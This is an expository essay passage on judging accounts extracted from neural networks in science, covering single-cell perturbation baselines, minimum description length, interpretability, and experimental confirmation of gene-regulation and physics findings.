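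Simulated cells avoid the problem of incomplete databases. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models*, simulated 128 genes with a fully known regulatory network and trained a model based on scGPT to predict the effect of perturbing each gene. They used attribution to score how much the perturbation contributed to each gene's predicted activity, and compared the scores with the true network. They developed the analysis on one of two simulated cell types and looked at the other only after finalizing their procedure, so the results for the second type are use-novel.

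The attribution scores recovered direct regulatory links about as well as the model's own predicted changes did. A network's outputs are a useful baseline for any extracted account, because the account adds little if it recovers no more than a simple list of those outputs does.

In a more realistic test, the team assumed that biologists know the direct targets only among the six genes that change most after each perturbation. The attribution scores clearly beat two controls, one with random targets and one with shuffled perturbations. Those results alone would have suggested that the scores identify direct targets. However, the scores did not significantly beat rewired networks in which each gene kept the same number of links. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues conclude that the scores identify genes that respond strongly but do not show which of them the perturbed gene regulates directly.

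### The networks against simple averages

These studies test accounts of the networks, and a network could still be a good predictor even if its attention is a poor map of regulation. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested the predictions of scGPT, Geneformer and five other networks. In one experiment, biologists had boosted 100 genes singly and 124 pairs of genes together. The simplest serious baseline adds up the separate effects:

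activity after A and B = activity after A + activity after B − normal activity

All seven networks had substantially larger errors than this formula, although they had trained on half of the pairs and the formula uses none of them. The formula can't predict *interactions*, where the combined effect of two genes differs from the sum of their separate effects. But no network was better at finding interactions than a rule that always predicts normal activity.

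The team also tested several of the networks on single-gene perturbations that were not in the training data. None consistently beat simply predicting the average over the training perturbations. A linear model that used data from perturbation experiments in a different type of cell beat all the other methods. Measurements of interventions thus seem to have helped more than millions of measurements of undisturbed cells.

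Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues asked the networks' developers to review the team's code. The developers of one network, CPA, sent a correction, but the team kept the original code because the correction made CPA's results worse. The team also suggests that earlier papers had looked more favorable because the linear model that scGPT's developers used for comparison was apparently set up to predict no change for any new perturbation.

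Other comparisons gave similar results. *Systema* tested two simple averages on ten datasets and found that they performed about as well as scGPT and two other methods. *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) presented a simple baseline that outperformed the best deep learning methods. *The Delta Gap* (2026) found that a linear baseline outperformed every deep model it tested on one large dataset.

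Some evidence favors the networks, mostly from developers of newer ones. *PerturbDiff* (2026) warns that simple baselines may do well on one dataset and fail on others, and its own network did best on two large datasets. *In-silico biological discovery with large perturbation models* (2025) reports that its model significantly outperformed existing methods in every setting tested. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* concludes that "the jury is still out", because some recent comparisons use measures on which the networks do better.

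The choice of measure matters because always predicting the average can give a small error. That prediction is the same for every perturbation, so a biologist can't use it to learn how two of them differ. In the simulated cells, the model of Rezaei Jafari and colleagues had a larger error than the average (0.855 against 0.606), but its predictions were distinct enough to identify most of the perturbations. Which predicts better depends on what the predictions are used for.

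### Tide tables and evolution

An account can predict very well without being much of a theory. A 13th-century table gives the time of high water at London Bridge for each day of the moon's cycle, adding 48 minutes a day. Its predictions were use-novel, since they concerned tides that had not happened yet, and they were more accurate than assuming the same time as the day before. But the table doesn't explain why the tides follow the moon, and it doesn't help in another harbor. Isaac Newton explained the link in 1687, but sailors kept using tables because their harbors were too irregular for his theory to give accurate times.

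Evolutionary biology has the opposite problem. Natural selection is about as well established as any theory in science, but nobody can use it to predict which species will live in a certain forest in a million years, because too much depends on chance mutations and future conditions. The philosopher Karl Popper called Darwinism a "metaphysical research programme" rather than a testable theory, though he later withdrew this.

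Parts of evolutionary theory do make precise predictions. In 1967, the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out the best proportion of sons for a mother whose sons compete only with the sons of the other mothers at the same place. With n mothers, it is

(n − 1) / 2n

or a quarter for two mothers and 45 per cent for ten, and wasps that breed this way follow the trend. Other predictions are vaguer but still risky. Neil Shubin and colleagues looked for a fish with the beginnings of limbs in Arctic rocks about 375 million years old, because that was the right age for one, and in 2004 they found *Tiktaalik*.

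It would be too strict to reject a map of gene regulation only because it can't predict how much each gene will change. But people who defend such a map should be able to name some observation that would count against it. For instance, if protein A regulates gene B by binding to the DNA next to it, B should stop responding to A once a biologist deletes that stretch of DNA.

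## Compression

Someone who has the first time in the London Bridge tide table and the rule "add 48 minutes a day" can work out all the others. Together they are a *compression* of the table, because they take up less space and still let a reader recover the entries. Many scientists and philosophers think a theory does the same for observations on a larger scale.

A short account that fits a lot of data is worth taking seriously because it is unlikely to fit by luck. Twenty bits are enough for about a million different statements. Suppose each statement is a guess at the results of 100 coin tosses. Each guess has a 1 in 2¹⁰⁰ chance of being right about every toss, so the chance that any of the million is right is about 1 in 2⁸⁰. If one of them matches, luck is not a credible explanation. But there are as many 100-bit statements as there are possible series of 100 tosses, so one of those will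 match whatever happens.

### Counting bits

In 1978, the information theorist Jorma Rissanen turned this idea into a rule for choosing hypotheses, the *minimum description length* principle. It favors the hypothesis H with the smallest value of

L(H) + L(D | H)

where L(H) is the number of bits it takes to state H, and L(D | H) is the number it takes to state the data D to someone who already knows H. If H gives the data a probability of P(D | H), the best code for them needs about −log₂ P(D | H) bits. A vague hypothesis is short, but the data still take many bits to state. An overfitted hypothesis leaves little to add but is itself long.

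Choosing the smallest total is equivalent to using Bayes' rule with a prior probability of 2^−L(H) for each hypothesis. Shorter hypotheses therefore start out more probable, and a hypothesis's length depends on the language it is written in.

For an extracted account, D can be either the network's outputs or measurements of the domain. An account that compresses the outputs is a short, faithful description of the network. Only an account that compresses the measurements can be considered a description of the domain. For example, "y = x² up to 1, then 2x − 1" describes the made-up ReLU network in a few symbols, but every measurement beyond x = 1 needs a correction.

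An account extracted from a neural network can sometimes both explain the network and teach us about the world. A team at Carnegie Mellon University and Princeton took a network of 60 million parameters that predicts how neurons in a macaque's visual cortex respond to images, and compressed it into models thousands of times simpler. These models predicted the neurons' responses about as well. But The Transmitter's *Trading places* warns that a simplified version of a network, like a circuit, may match the network only on familiar inputs.

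### The dark matter formula against its network

The dark matter formula that Cranmer and colleagues extracted from a graph network is simple enough to do the count by hand. Both the formula and the network predict δ, the overdensity at each halo. To send δ to someone who already has the halos' masses, positions and velocities, a sender could transmit either the formula or the network once, and then a correction for each halo.

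Suppose the errors follow a Laplace distribution, in which the probability of an error falls exponentially with its size. The average cost of a correction, in bits, is then

log₂(2e × average error / rounding unit)

where e is about 2.718 and the rounding unit is the precision to which the receiver needs δ. This unit cancels out in a comparison. The average error on the training halos was 0.0634 for the network and 0.0811 for the formula, so the network saves

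log₂(0.0811 / 0.0634) ≈ 0.36 bits per halo

or about 61,000 bits over some 173,000 training halos. At 16 bits each, that pays for fewer than 4,000 parameters.

Each of the network's two inner functions has two hidden layers of 500 units, and the messages contain 100 numbers. If each halo enters as seven numbers (its mass, three coordinates and three components of velocity), the network has about 613,000 parameters. These take 9.8 million bits, 160 times as many as the network saves. Dropping the 99 message numbers that hardly vary would still leave about 514,000 parameters. The formula's seven constants and roughly 20 symbols take a little over 200 bits.

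On the withheld halos, the network's larger errors take about 29,000 more bits to encode than the formula's, which removes nearly half of the network's saving even before its parameters are counted. The formula also saves 0.46 bits per halo on the full data, or 98,000 bits in total, compared with the simpler formula that the team designed by hand, and it uses only four more constants.

### Sending a network without its parameters

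This count charges the network too much, because the sender doesn't have to transmit its parameters. Sender and receiver can agree on a training program beforehand, including its random starting values. The sender transmits a first batch of data with a crude code, and both of them train the same network on it. The network's predictions then make the next batch cheaper to send, both sides train on that batch too, and so on. The total cost is

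Σ −log₂ P(next value | network trained on all earlier values)

plus the length of the training program. The network's size no longer appears directly. It matters only if a large network learns slowly, since its early predictions are then poor and need expensive corrections.

In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models* (2018), Léonard Blier and Yann Ollivier showed how much the coding method affects description length. One of their tests used the labels of 60,000 handwritten digits. Without a model, each label takes log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, or 199,000 bits in all. Listing a network's parameters takes millions of bits, but with sequential coding the total was about 4,000 bits. In *Sequential Learning of Neural Networks for Prequential MDL*, Bornschein, Li and Hutter (2022) reported much shorter descriptions than earlier work for several image datasets.

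So the network might compress the halo data better than the formula, provided its early corrections took no more than about 61,000 bits beyond what the finished network would have needed. For example, if it needed an extra 2 bits for each of the first 20,000 halos and 0.1 bits for each of the rest, the total would be 55,000 extra bits, and the network would compress the data slightly better. If it needed 4 extra bits for each of the first 20,000 instead, the formula would do better. To tell which example is closer to the truth, we would need the errors of networks trained on smaller samples of halos.

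Even if the network compressed the data better than the formula, nobody would have a short account of the halos. The receiver would have the same 613,000 unreadable parameters as the sender, and could only get them by working through the data. The formula fits on a postcard and is useful to someone who has no training data. A model can therefore compress data well in Rissanen's sense without providing a short statement that people can read.

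### Choosing one formula from a list

Symbolic regression typically returns a list with the best formula it found at each level of complexity, and someone has to choose. Cranmer and colleagues measure complexity by counting operators, constants and variables, with powers, exponentials, logarithms and IF statements weighted three times as heavily as other operators. They then pick the formula with the highest

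score = −Δlog(error) / Δcomplexity

where Δ is the change from the next simpler formula on the list. A high score means that the error drops by a large fraction for each unit of added complexity.

One of their lists comes from a simulated inverse-square force in two dimensions, and its formulas describe one number in the network's messages. If that number represents a component of the force, it should have the form m₂(aΔx + bΔy)/r³, where a and b depend on the direction the network uses. The table gives the more accurate formulas, with scores calculated from the published errors using natural logarithms.

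| Formula | Complexity | Average error | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| −184Δy/r² | 8 | 914 | 0.25 |
| −142m₂Δy/r³ | 12 | 160 | 0.44 |
| (2.78 − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 14 | 131 | 0.10 |
| (31.6Δx − 152m₂Δy)/r³ | 16 | 69 | 0.32 |
| (3.61 + 20.9Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 18 | 42 | 0.25 |
| (6.07 + 19.9m₂Δx − 154m₂Δy)/r³ | 20 | 18.4 | 0.42 |
| 0.162 + (5.62 + 20.3m₂Δx − 153m₂Δy)/r³ | 22 | 18.0 | 0.01 |

The winning formula, −142m₂Δy/r³, has the form of the true law, but it omits Δx, so its direction differs from the network's by about 7 degrees. Its error is almost nine times that of the formula with complexity 20, which fits the network better but contains the term 6.07/r³. That term depends on neither mass nor direction and has no counterpart in the simulated force.

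Minimizing description length would have selected the most complex formula. The search used 5,000 examples. With Laplace errors, going from complexity 20 to 22 shortens the encoding of the data by about 180 bits, while the extra constant and plus sign lengthen the formula by perhaps 20. The data here are the network's outputs, so with enough of them, describing the network's peculiarities as well as the force shortens the total description.

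Cranmer and colleagues compare their score to Occam's razor and report that it was the best at recovering known equations in their tests. That is a reasonable argument for using it on similar force laws, and for a simulated 1/r force it does select the right law, with both Δx and Δy. But success with known forces is little evidence that the score would find the right formula in biology.

The result also depends on which operators the search may use. One simulated force is zero at distances below 2, and the search described it correctly as

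IF(r > 2, 0.15rΔy + 0.19rΔx, 0) − 0.038

Without an IF operator, even an approximation of the jump would probably have required a more complex formula. In another simulation, the same operator contributed to a wrong answer, in which the force changed strength depending on whether Δz was positive. The team also supplied the distance r directly. If the search had to build it from the displacements as √(Δx² + Δy²), every formula containing the distance would have been more complex.

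The choice of language matters less when there is more data. By a theorem about description length, switching from one general-purpose programming language to another changes the length of any shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, roughly the length of a program that translates between them. That difference is negligible for millions of bits of data. But a translation program can easily be longer than a formula of 20 symbols, so whether one short formula is simpler than another may depend mainly on the notation.

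### Unification and understanding

In *Explanation and Scientific Understanding* (1974), the philosopher Michael Friedman argued that science increases our understanding by reducing the number of independent phenomena we have to accept as given. For example, people once had to accept separate laws for how gases respond to pressure and how fast they diffuse. The kinetic theory derives both from the motion of molecules.

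Counting phenomena or laws is hard, because anyone can join two unrelated laws with "and" and call the result one law. In *Explanatory Unification* (1981), Philip Kitcher proposed counting patterns of argument instead, since joining laws with "and" doesn't reduce the number of patterns. A unifying theory derives many conclusions using the same few patterns. For example, physicists use one pattern for a planet, a pendulum and a cannonball when they identify the forces on each, add them up and calculate the acceleration.

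The benefit of unification can also be counted in bits, because a law that covers several fields has to be stated only once. If a law takes 200 bits to state and saves 150 bits in each field, using it makes a description of planets alone 50 bits longer, but makes a description of planets and pendulums together 100 bits shorter. By this standard, the dark matter formula has compressed data from one simulated universe but has not yet unified anything.

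Daniel Wilkenfeld applies the idea to people in *Understanding as Compression* (2019). On his account, someone understands a thing if she can use a compact representation of it to generate the information she needs. Someone who can apply the 48-minute rule therefore understands the tide times a little better than someone who has memorized a tide table. A representation's usefulness depends on who has it, since a formula doesn't help someone who can't do the algebra. A representation can also be useful in this sense without being true, since an astrologer can generate a great deal of information from a few rules.

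### Short formulas without an explanation

In *On the Definition and Importance of Interpretability in Scientific Machine Learning*, Rowan and Doostan (2025) criticize the common practice of calling extracted equations *interpretable* because they are short. They think a known physical meaning for the terms is what matters in science, but only two of the 16 works they compare on discovering equations from data require it. All 16 associate interpretability with short formulas, and half also want it to be easy to see how a formula behaves over a wide range of inputs.

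They give the example of a beam fixed at one end, with a force F bending the other end by a distance u. A search might return

u = λ₁F − λ₂F²

where λ₁ and λ₂ are positive constants. If λ₁ is 2 and λ₂ is 0.1, the beam bends most at a force of 10, and at a force of 20 it doesn't bend at all. An engineer would reject this at once and use the formula only for small forces. But suppose F is the number of hours a student spends preparing for a test, and u is the result relative to the average. The formula is just as short, but it is no longer obvious whether the decline is real. The engineer spotted the error because she knows about beams, not because the formula is short.

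Rowan and Doostan propose calling a learned model interpretable if scientists can derive it from basic physical principles, or if it fills in an empirical part of a model derived that way. A long formula can pass this test. They discuss one for the energy stored in a deformed material, which is hard to take in at a glance but has a clear physical role. Kepler's laws were short and predicted well, but they failed the test when he published them because nobody could derive them until Newton did about 70 years later.

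Under this definition, a new basic principle can't be interpretable, because there is nothing more basic to derive it from. Rowan and Doostan accept this. Their definition is therefore a poor test of whether an account is a theory, since Newton's law of gravitation would have failed it. It is better as a test of whether an account fits into existing knowledge.

A derivation doesn't guarantee truth either. Newton derived a formula for the speed of sound in air, √(P/ρ), where P is the pressure and ρ the density. It gives about 280 metres per second at 0°C, but the true speed is 331. The result is too low because Newton assumed that the air's temperature stays constant as a sound wave passes. In the 19th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace corrected the formula by multiplying the pressure by about 1.4, which made it more accurate but slightly longer.

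Other short formulas owe their success mostly to a lack of data. In the 18th century, astronomers noticed that the planets' distances from the sun roughly follow

distance = 0.4 + 0.3 × 2ⁿ

in units of the earth's distance, with n going up in whole numbers from Venus outwards and Mercury at 0.4. The formula matched all six known planets to about 5 per cent, if one skipped a value of n between Mars and Jupiter. Uranus and the asteroid Ceres, discovered later, fitted too. But Neptune turned out to be at 30, and the formula gives 39. Counting bits would have been a useful warning. Six distances at this precision take only about 30 bits to state, and the formula, its constants and its exceptions take about as many.

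In some domains, even the shortest accurate theory may be long. Rowan and Doostan call the belief that nature reduces to a few principles "sparse reductionism", and they note that some complex systems do not seem to reduce this way. Gene regulation could be an example. Humans have roughly 1,600 transcription factors and 20,000 protein-coding genes, which gives 32 million possible links. If one in a hundred were real and the real links followed no pattern, specifying them would take about 2.6 million bits. Shared rules about where proteins bind to DNA would shorten the list, but it would be unlikely to fit on one line.

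Under minimum description length, a map this long can still be a good compression if it saves more than 2.6 million bits over all the measurements it helps to predict. It is, however, too long for people to keep in their heads.

Rowan and Doostan still see a use for short equations that nobody can yet explain. A derivation from physical principles could end in a short equation, but it is very unlikely to end in the millions of terms of a neural network. Kepler's laws were short enough for Newton to derive, which let him check his mechanics. They doubt that brevity is as useful for relations that scientists only ever measure, such as how much a particular material stretches under a load.

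### Does neuroscience need theories that fit in a head?

Neuroscientists have taken up this question because several teams are now training large networks on recordings of brain activity. In November 2026, Bing Wen Brunton and Patrick Mineault debated in *The Journal of Neuroscience* whether networks that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works. The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that Meta, Stanford University and Neuralink were among the groups that released or began building such networks that year.

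The neuroscientist Anthony Zador (2026) argues in *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, published in The Transmitter, that understanding requires compression. He describes a theory as a short description that accounts for a much larger set of observations. His example is Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's four-variable model of the electrical pulse in a nerve cell. People can run such a theory in their heads, and he thinks this ability produces the feeling of understanding. Neural networks don't have to fit into a human head, so they can be much less compressed.

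Zador concedes that if predictions alone lead to drugs that work, the public will probably be satisfied without an explanation. He still defends compression because short principles carry over from one problem to another. He says predictions barely improved when Newton's physics replaced Ptolemy's circles, but one law now covered orbits, falling apples and tides.

This leaves out Kepler, whose tables of 1627 were much more accurate than those based on Ptolemy. The comparison works better between Newton and Kepler. Zador also relies on the differing force laws from Vafa and colleagues' transformer, which probably came from a failed search. His point about carrying principles over still seems right, but it doesn't depend on how much a human mind can hold, since a machine that had to predict orbits and tides would also benefit from one law that covers both.

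Some large networks seem to find regularities that brains share. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* points out that these networks can learn from recordings of different animals and related brain areas, and suggests that neural activity may follow something like a common grammar. If so, recordings from many brains are compressible. But a grammar can be much shorter than everything people write with it and still be too long to remember. One detailed grammar of English is more than 1,800 pages long.

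Compression is therefore evidence of truth and a condition of human use, but in different senses. If an account shortens the description of the data by many bits, even counting its own length, it very probably reflects a regularity in the data. That regularity may not be causal or persist elsewhere. The asthma rule, for example, would also have shortened a list of deaths from pneumonia. People also need the account itself to be short enough to work with, but its length alone is evidence of truth only where there are other reasons to expect short laws. Physicists have such reasons for forces between particles, but a biologist who extracts a one-line law of gene regulation should probably be suspicious of it.

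## Independent experimental confirmation

An account can be short, predict new data and transfer to new regimes, and still describe the measuring equipment instead of the domain. An experiment can rule this out if its result doesn't depend on the network or share the errors in the training data. But no experiment is new in every respect, so the value of a successful one depends on what was new about it.

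### Four ways for a test to be new

Suppose a measurement can be wrong for several reasons at once:

measured value = true value + instrument error + laboratory error + chance error

A new *sample* brings new chance errors, so patterns that were only noise in the first sample tend to disappear. The other errors stay. If the chance error has a standard deviation of σ and the instrument always reads too high by b, the average of n measurements has an expected squared error of

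b² + σ²/n

With a bias of b = 2 and a noise standard deviation of σ = 10, the mean squared error of the average, b² + σ²/n, is 8 for n = 25 measurements and 4.01 for n = 10,000. More data from the same instrument can't bring it below b² = 4.

An instrument that works differently enough to avoid the original's fault can expose b. Repeating the experiment in another laboratory removes the effect of unwritten habits, such as how long a technician leaves cells on ice or which odd readings an analyst throws out. But if that laboratory follows the same protocol with the same kind of instrument, it will repeat the instrument's error.

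An *intervention* guards against mistaking an association for a cause, which an account can do even if every measured value is correct. The asthma rule, for example, came from a real pattern in the records. However, interventions can have side effects, which introduce a new source of error.

A test cannot reveal a confound in the training data if the test has the same confound. This is easy to overlook when the confound comes from an instrument that every laboratory uses.

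### Patterns that belonged to an enzyme

Cells pack most of their DNA tightly around proteins, and regulatory proteins tend to bind where the DNA is open. To find the open stretches, biologists can add DNase I, an enzyme that cuts any DNA it can reach, and count the cuts at each position. But the enzyme also cuts some short sequences more readily than others.

*ChromBPNet* describes networks that predict these counts from the DNA sequence. Attribution scores for the uncorrected predictions highlighted patterns that came from the enzyme's preferences. Someone who read the scores as "these bases help keep the DNA open" would have been wrong about the cell, even though the network did use those bases.

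To check this, the researchers trained another network on background DNA, away from the open stretches. It learned variants of the enzyme's known preferred sequence, which matched the suspicious patterns in the first network's scores. The researchers then built the enzyme's preference into the model so that they could remove it. In one 140-base stretch on chromosome 20, the corrected scores highlighted binding sites for two known proteins, CTCF and ZBTB7A. Two other correction methods left the false patterns in place.

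Testing on held-out data would not have exposed the problem, because the enzyme has the same cutting preferences in every sample and laboratory, so learning them helps a network predict new counts. Cutting purified DNA, which has no proteins attached, or using an enzyme with different preferences would have exposed it.

### A drug that works and the reason it works

An experiment can confirm a network's output without confirming the account extracted from it. For example, in 2020 James Collins's laboratory used a neural network to discover halicin, a compound that kills bacteria. The review *Artificial intelligence for antimicrobial resistance* notes that the discovery came without a mechanistic explanation.

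In later work, Felix Wong, Collins and colleagues searched the molecules for *substructures*, groups of connected atoms that could account for the network's predictions. This led them to a new class of compounds that act against two kinds of drug-resistant bacteria, and the compounds also worked in infected mice. There are three claims one could make about them:

1. The compounds kill the bacteria.
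2. They do so because they contain the substructure.
3. They do so by dissipating the bacteria's *proton motive force*, a gradient across the cell membrane that bacteria use to store energy.

The recovery of infected mice supports the network's prediction. To test the extracted account as a claim about chemistry, chemists can change the substructure and leave the rest of the molecule alone, then keep the substructure and change the rest. If the account is right, the first change should destroy the activity and the second should mostly preserve it.

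The third claim needs evidence about bacterial membranes, which a list of substructures doesn't contain. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says the team has "pretty strong evidence" for it. Halicin appears to work in a similar way, and biologists could find that out without an explanation from the network. The review calls the move from black-box to explainable models a "pivotal maturation". That may be true for the second claim, since chemists who know which part of a molecule matters can design better versions of it, but it is hard to see what the substructures contributed to the third.

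### Editing a binding site

The most direct way to test an account of gene regulation is to change the DNA. *Base-resolution models of transcription factor binding reveal soft motif syntax* (Avsec, Weilert and colleagues, 2021) reports such a test of an account extracted from a network called BPNet.

The BPNet team studied four transcription factors in mouse embryonic stem cells, including Sox2 and Nanog. Transcription factors are proteins that bind to short DNA sequences called *motifs*. To find where each one binds, they used an antibody to pull it out of the cells along with the DNA attached to it. An enzyme then trimmed the DNA until it reached the protein, and sequencing showed where the enzyme had stopped. BPNet learned to predict these stopping points, base by base, from 1,000 bases of DNA.

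To extract rules, the team experimented on the network. They inserted a Nanog motif into random sequences and recorded the average height h_A of the predicted Nanog signal. They then added a Sox2 motif at a distance d and recorded the new height h_AB:

effect of the Sox2 motif on Nanog = h_AB / h_A

A ratio above 1 means that, in the network's predictions, the Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind. Repeating this for other pairs and distances produced two striking rules:

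- A Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind nearby, but a Nanog motif doesn't help Sox2.
- Nanog binds best when its motif is a multiple of about 10.5 bases from a partner motif. This is one full turn of the DNA helix, so both motifs then face the same side.

Five networks trained on different parts of the data gave the same patterns. The rules closely summarize the network's outputs, so there is little doubt that they are faithful to it, at least on sequences like those the team tested.

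Avsec and colleagues then edited the DNA of living stem cells. They chose a region with both motifs and changed two bases in one motif or the other. For each edit, they grew three separate lines of cells and measured binding again.

| Edit | Sox2 binding | Nanog binding |
|---|---|---|
| Sox2 motif, TTG to AGG | lost at the motif | almost completely lost near the edit, reduced at the Nanog motif |
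| Nanog motif, TGA to GGC | no noticeable change | lost at the motif, reduced nearby |

The network had predicted all of this. Its good prediction for the unedited DNA is not a test, because the region is on chromosome 10, which was used in training. But the training data came from unedited cells, so the predictions for the edited DNA were use-novel.

The result is strong evidence that this Sox2 motif helps Nanog bind in this region, but weaker evidence that Nanog motifs don't help Sox2. According to the published coordinates, the two edited motifs are about 120 bases apart, while the network's strongest interactions between Sox2 and Nanog occur within 35 bases. Even if a Nanog motif did help Sox2 at close range, this edit might not have shown it.

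The edits didn't test the 10.5-base rule, because they left the distance between the motifs unchanged. However, *MEPP* used a different statistical method and a different binding assay, and also found that Sox2 motifs near bound Nanog motifs are spaced at intervals of about 10 bases.

But both studies looked at the same mouse genome. Stretches of DNA called retrotransposons have copied themselves all over it, and each copy repeats the same distances between motifs. Avsec and colleagues found that 83 per cent of the most common distances came from virus-like elements of this kind. Testing more mice wouldn't help, since they all inherit the copies. Both teams filtered out repeated DNA, but this removes only recognizable copies. A better test would be to insert five bases between two motifs, turning one to the opposite side of the helix. Nanog binding should fall, and inserting about five more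 should restore it.

Another laboratory provided broader evidence, covering many regions. It had removed Oct4 or Sox2 from stem cells and used a different instrument to measure which stretches of DNA became less open. Those stretches overlapped with more of BPNet's highly ranked motifs than with those of two standard programs. This intervention supports only the claim that BPNet can locate motifs that matter, not either of the two rules.

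Biologists can also test the motifs themselves outside living cells. *JASPAR 2026*, a database of binding motifs, includes motifs from BPNet networks for 240 human transcription factors, and its curators checked that such experiments support them. A purified protein tested alone can't reach a site by attaching to another protein, as it can in a cell, so these experiments show whether it binds the motif directly. For the same reason, testing one protein at a time can't confirm that Sox2 helps Nanog bind.

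### From one site to a general rule

In a follow-up from the same laboratory, *Cooperativity enables widespread role of low-affinity motifs in chromatin accessibility*, Weilert, Brennan and colleagues (2026) tested a different network. They trained it to predict how open the DNA is and used it to find *low-affinity* motifs, which match a protein's preferred sequence poorly but can still have an effect.

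The first test compared the motifs with binding data that had not been used to train the network. These data came from a different instrument but the same type of cell. Most of the motifs, including many of the weak ones, had a clear binding signal for the right protein.

They then edited a weak motif with five mismatches, apparently in the same region as the 2021 edits. The DNA around it became significantly less open, although the change differed slightly from the network's prediction. This supports the claim that the weak motif matters, but not the exact effect size the network predicted.

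The extracted account was the more general claim that weak motifs depend more on their neighbors than strong ones do. In the network, strong motifs for the Oct4–Sox2 pair had about 35 per cent more effect in their natural surroundings than in random DNA, while weak ones had about 300 per cent more. To test the influence of neighbors, Weilert and colleagues edited two Sox2 motifs in another region, one close to a strong motif and one further away. They concluded that identical motifs can have different effects depending on what is nearby. Editing a single motif couldn't have shown this, because it doesn't vary the surroundings.

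### The assumptions behind a successful experiment

In 1906, the physicist Pierre Duhem argued that an experiment never tests a hypothesis on its own. To predict that Nanog binding will fall after the Sox2 edit, biologists need more than the rule about Sox2 and Nanog. They also have to assume that the antibody recognizes Nanog, that the edit disabled the Sox2 motif without creating some other binding site, and that editing didn't damage the cells in another way. In symbols, the prediction E follows from the hypothesis H only together with the other assumptions:

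H and A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ imply E

If E is false, at least one of the premises that imply it must be false, but logic doesn't show which. If E is true, the premises have passed the test together, though a false one may have helped them pass. For example, the new letters AGG might attract a protein that keeps Nanog away.

Researchers can test some of these assumptions separately. Avsec and colleagues used three cell lines per edit, which makes accidental damage in one line an unlikely explanation. They also found that binding at known sites elsewhere in the genome was indistinguishable from binding in unedited cells. But all three lines with the Sox2 edit contained AGG, so comparing them can't rule out a protein that binds to that sequence. Researchers could rule this out by disabling the same motif with different letters.

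A hypothetical calculation shows how much the assumptions matter. Suppose that, before the experiment, the account has a 50 per cent chance of being true. The experiment is certain to succeed if the account and all the other assumptions are true, and has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding if any of them is false.

| Chance that the other assumptions hold | Chance that the account is true after a success | After a failure |
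|---|---|---|
| 90% | 82% | 9% |
| 50% | 75% | 33% |

Doubtful assumptions behind an experiment make a success somewhat less convincing, but they matter far more when a prediction fails, because the failure can be blamed on them. The regulatory links that Kendiukhov tested can be defended this way, since a cell may compensate for a suppressed gene and hide the effect of a real link.

A shared confound, by contrast, weakens a success, because the experiment is then likely to succeed even if the account is false.

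Experiments remain useful despite Duhem's argument, which gives researchers a reason to vary their assumptions from one experiment to the next. If an account passes tests with different antibodies, edits and cells, no single faulty assumption can explain all the successes.

### Weighing dust particles

Physicists have also tried to get independent checks from a single set of data. A *dusty plasma* is an electrically charged gas with small particles floating in it, as in Saturn's rings. Yu, Abdelaleem and colleagues (2023), in *Learning force laws in many-body systems*, tracked between 9 and 18 plastic spheres, each about a hundredth of a millimetre wide, as they circulated in argon. They trained three networks together, one for each part of a sphere's horizontal acceleration:

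acceleration = effect of the other spheres + effect of the surroundings − γ × velocity

Here γ is the drag coefficient, which measures how strongly the gas slows the sphere down.

In all five experiments, the sum predicted held-out data with an R² above 0.99. As Yu and colleagues point out, this doesn't show that each part is right. One network might overestimate the drag while another offsets the error. They therefore used the networks to calculate each sphere's mass in two ways.

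The first uses the drag. An established formula gives γ = 12.2P/d, where P is the gas pressure in pascals and d the diameter in micrometres. At a pressure of 1 pascal, a γ of 0.95 per second gives a diameter of 12.8 micrometres. With the known density of the plastic, this gives a mass of about 1.65 billionths of a gram. The test is demanding because the mass depends on the cube of the diameter, so a 5 per cent error in γ changes the mass by about 16 per cent.

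The second uses the forces between spheres. Two spheres at the same height should push each other equally hard, so the lighter one accelerates more. For one pair, the network's two curves coincided after the team scaled one by 2.6, which means one sphere is 2.6 times as heavy as the other. The forces alone don't fix the overall scale of the masses, so the team set it using the manufacturer's average for the largest spheres.

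The two sets of masses agreed very well. Yu and colleagues call them independent, and they do rest on different physics. If the networks had failed to separate drag from repulsion, the two sets would probably have disagreed, so their agreement is good evidence that the networks separated the forces correctly.

But both sets come from the same recordings and networks trained together. The networks also identify each sphere only by its average height, on the assumption that heavier spheres float lower. If two spheres of different mass had the same average height, both methods would give them the same mass. The main outside measurement is the manufacturer's figure, which checks the overall scale of the drag estimates rather than the mass of each sphere.

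The paper's discovery concerns how a sphere's charge q depends on its mass m. In the usual theory, q grows as m^(1/3), so a sphere four times as heavy should have 1.6 times the charge. Yu and colleagues fitted a standard formula for electrical repulsion to the network's forces and found exponents between 0.30 and 0.80, depending on the experiment. At 0.80, the heavier sphere would have three times the charge.

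To check that this result wasn't an artefact of their method, they simulated 15 spheres that obeyed the usual theory. The method returned a power of 0.31, close to the correct value. It also correctly found that the range of the repulsion was nearly the same for all the simulated spheres, whereas in the real experiments it varied almost threefold. However, it underestimated the simulated range by about 35 per cent. The simulation makes an artefact less likely, provided that real plasma resembles the simulated plasma.

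Nobody in the study measured the charges in another way, so the new charge law has less support than the masses. The claim that the power rises with gas pressure has even less, because the five experiments used only three pressures and also varied in the number of spheres and the plasma conditions. Changing only the pressure, with the same spheres, would be fairly simple and a much better test.

### If the experiment decides, does faithfulness matter?

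Someone could accept all this and conclude that faithfulness is a distraction, because a network is a source of ideas like any other. If editing a Sox2 motif reduces Nanog binding, then the motif helps Nanog bind, regardless of what any network computes. Chemists accept that the benzene molecule is a ring even though August Kekulé said the idea came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its tail.

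Thorough experiments can establish a claim without relying on the network it came from, but most claims from networks are never tested that thoroughly. BPNet's analysis mapped 241,005 motifs, and Avsec and colleagues edited two. Their case for applying the rules to the other motifs depends partly on the network's accuracy across the genome, which supports the rules only if they describe what the network does. If they don't, the experiment supports a claim about one region, and the network's accuracy adds no further support.

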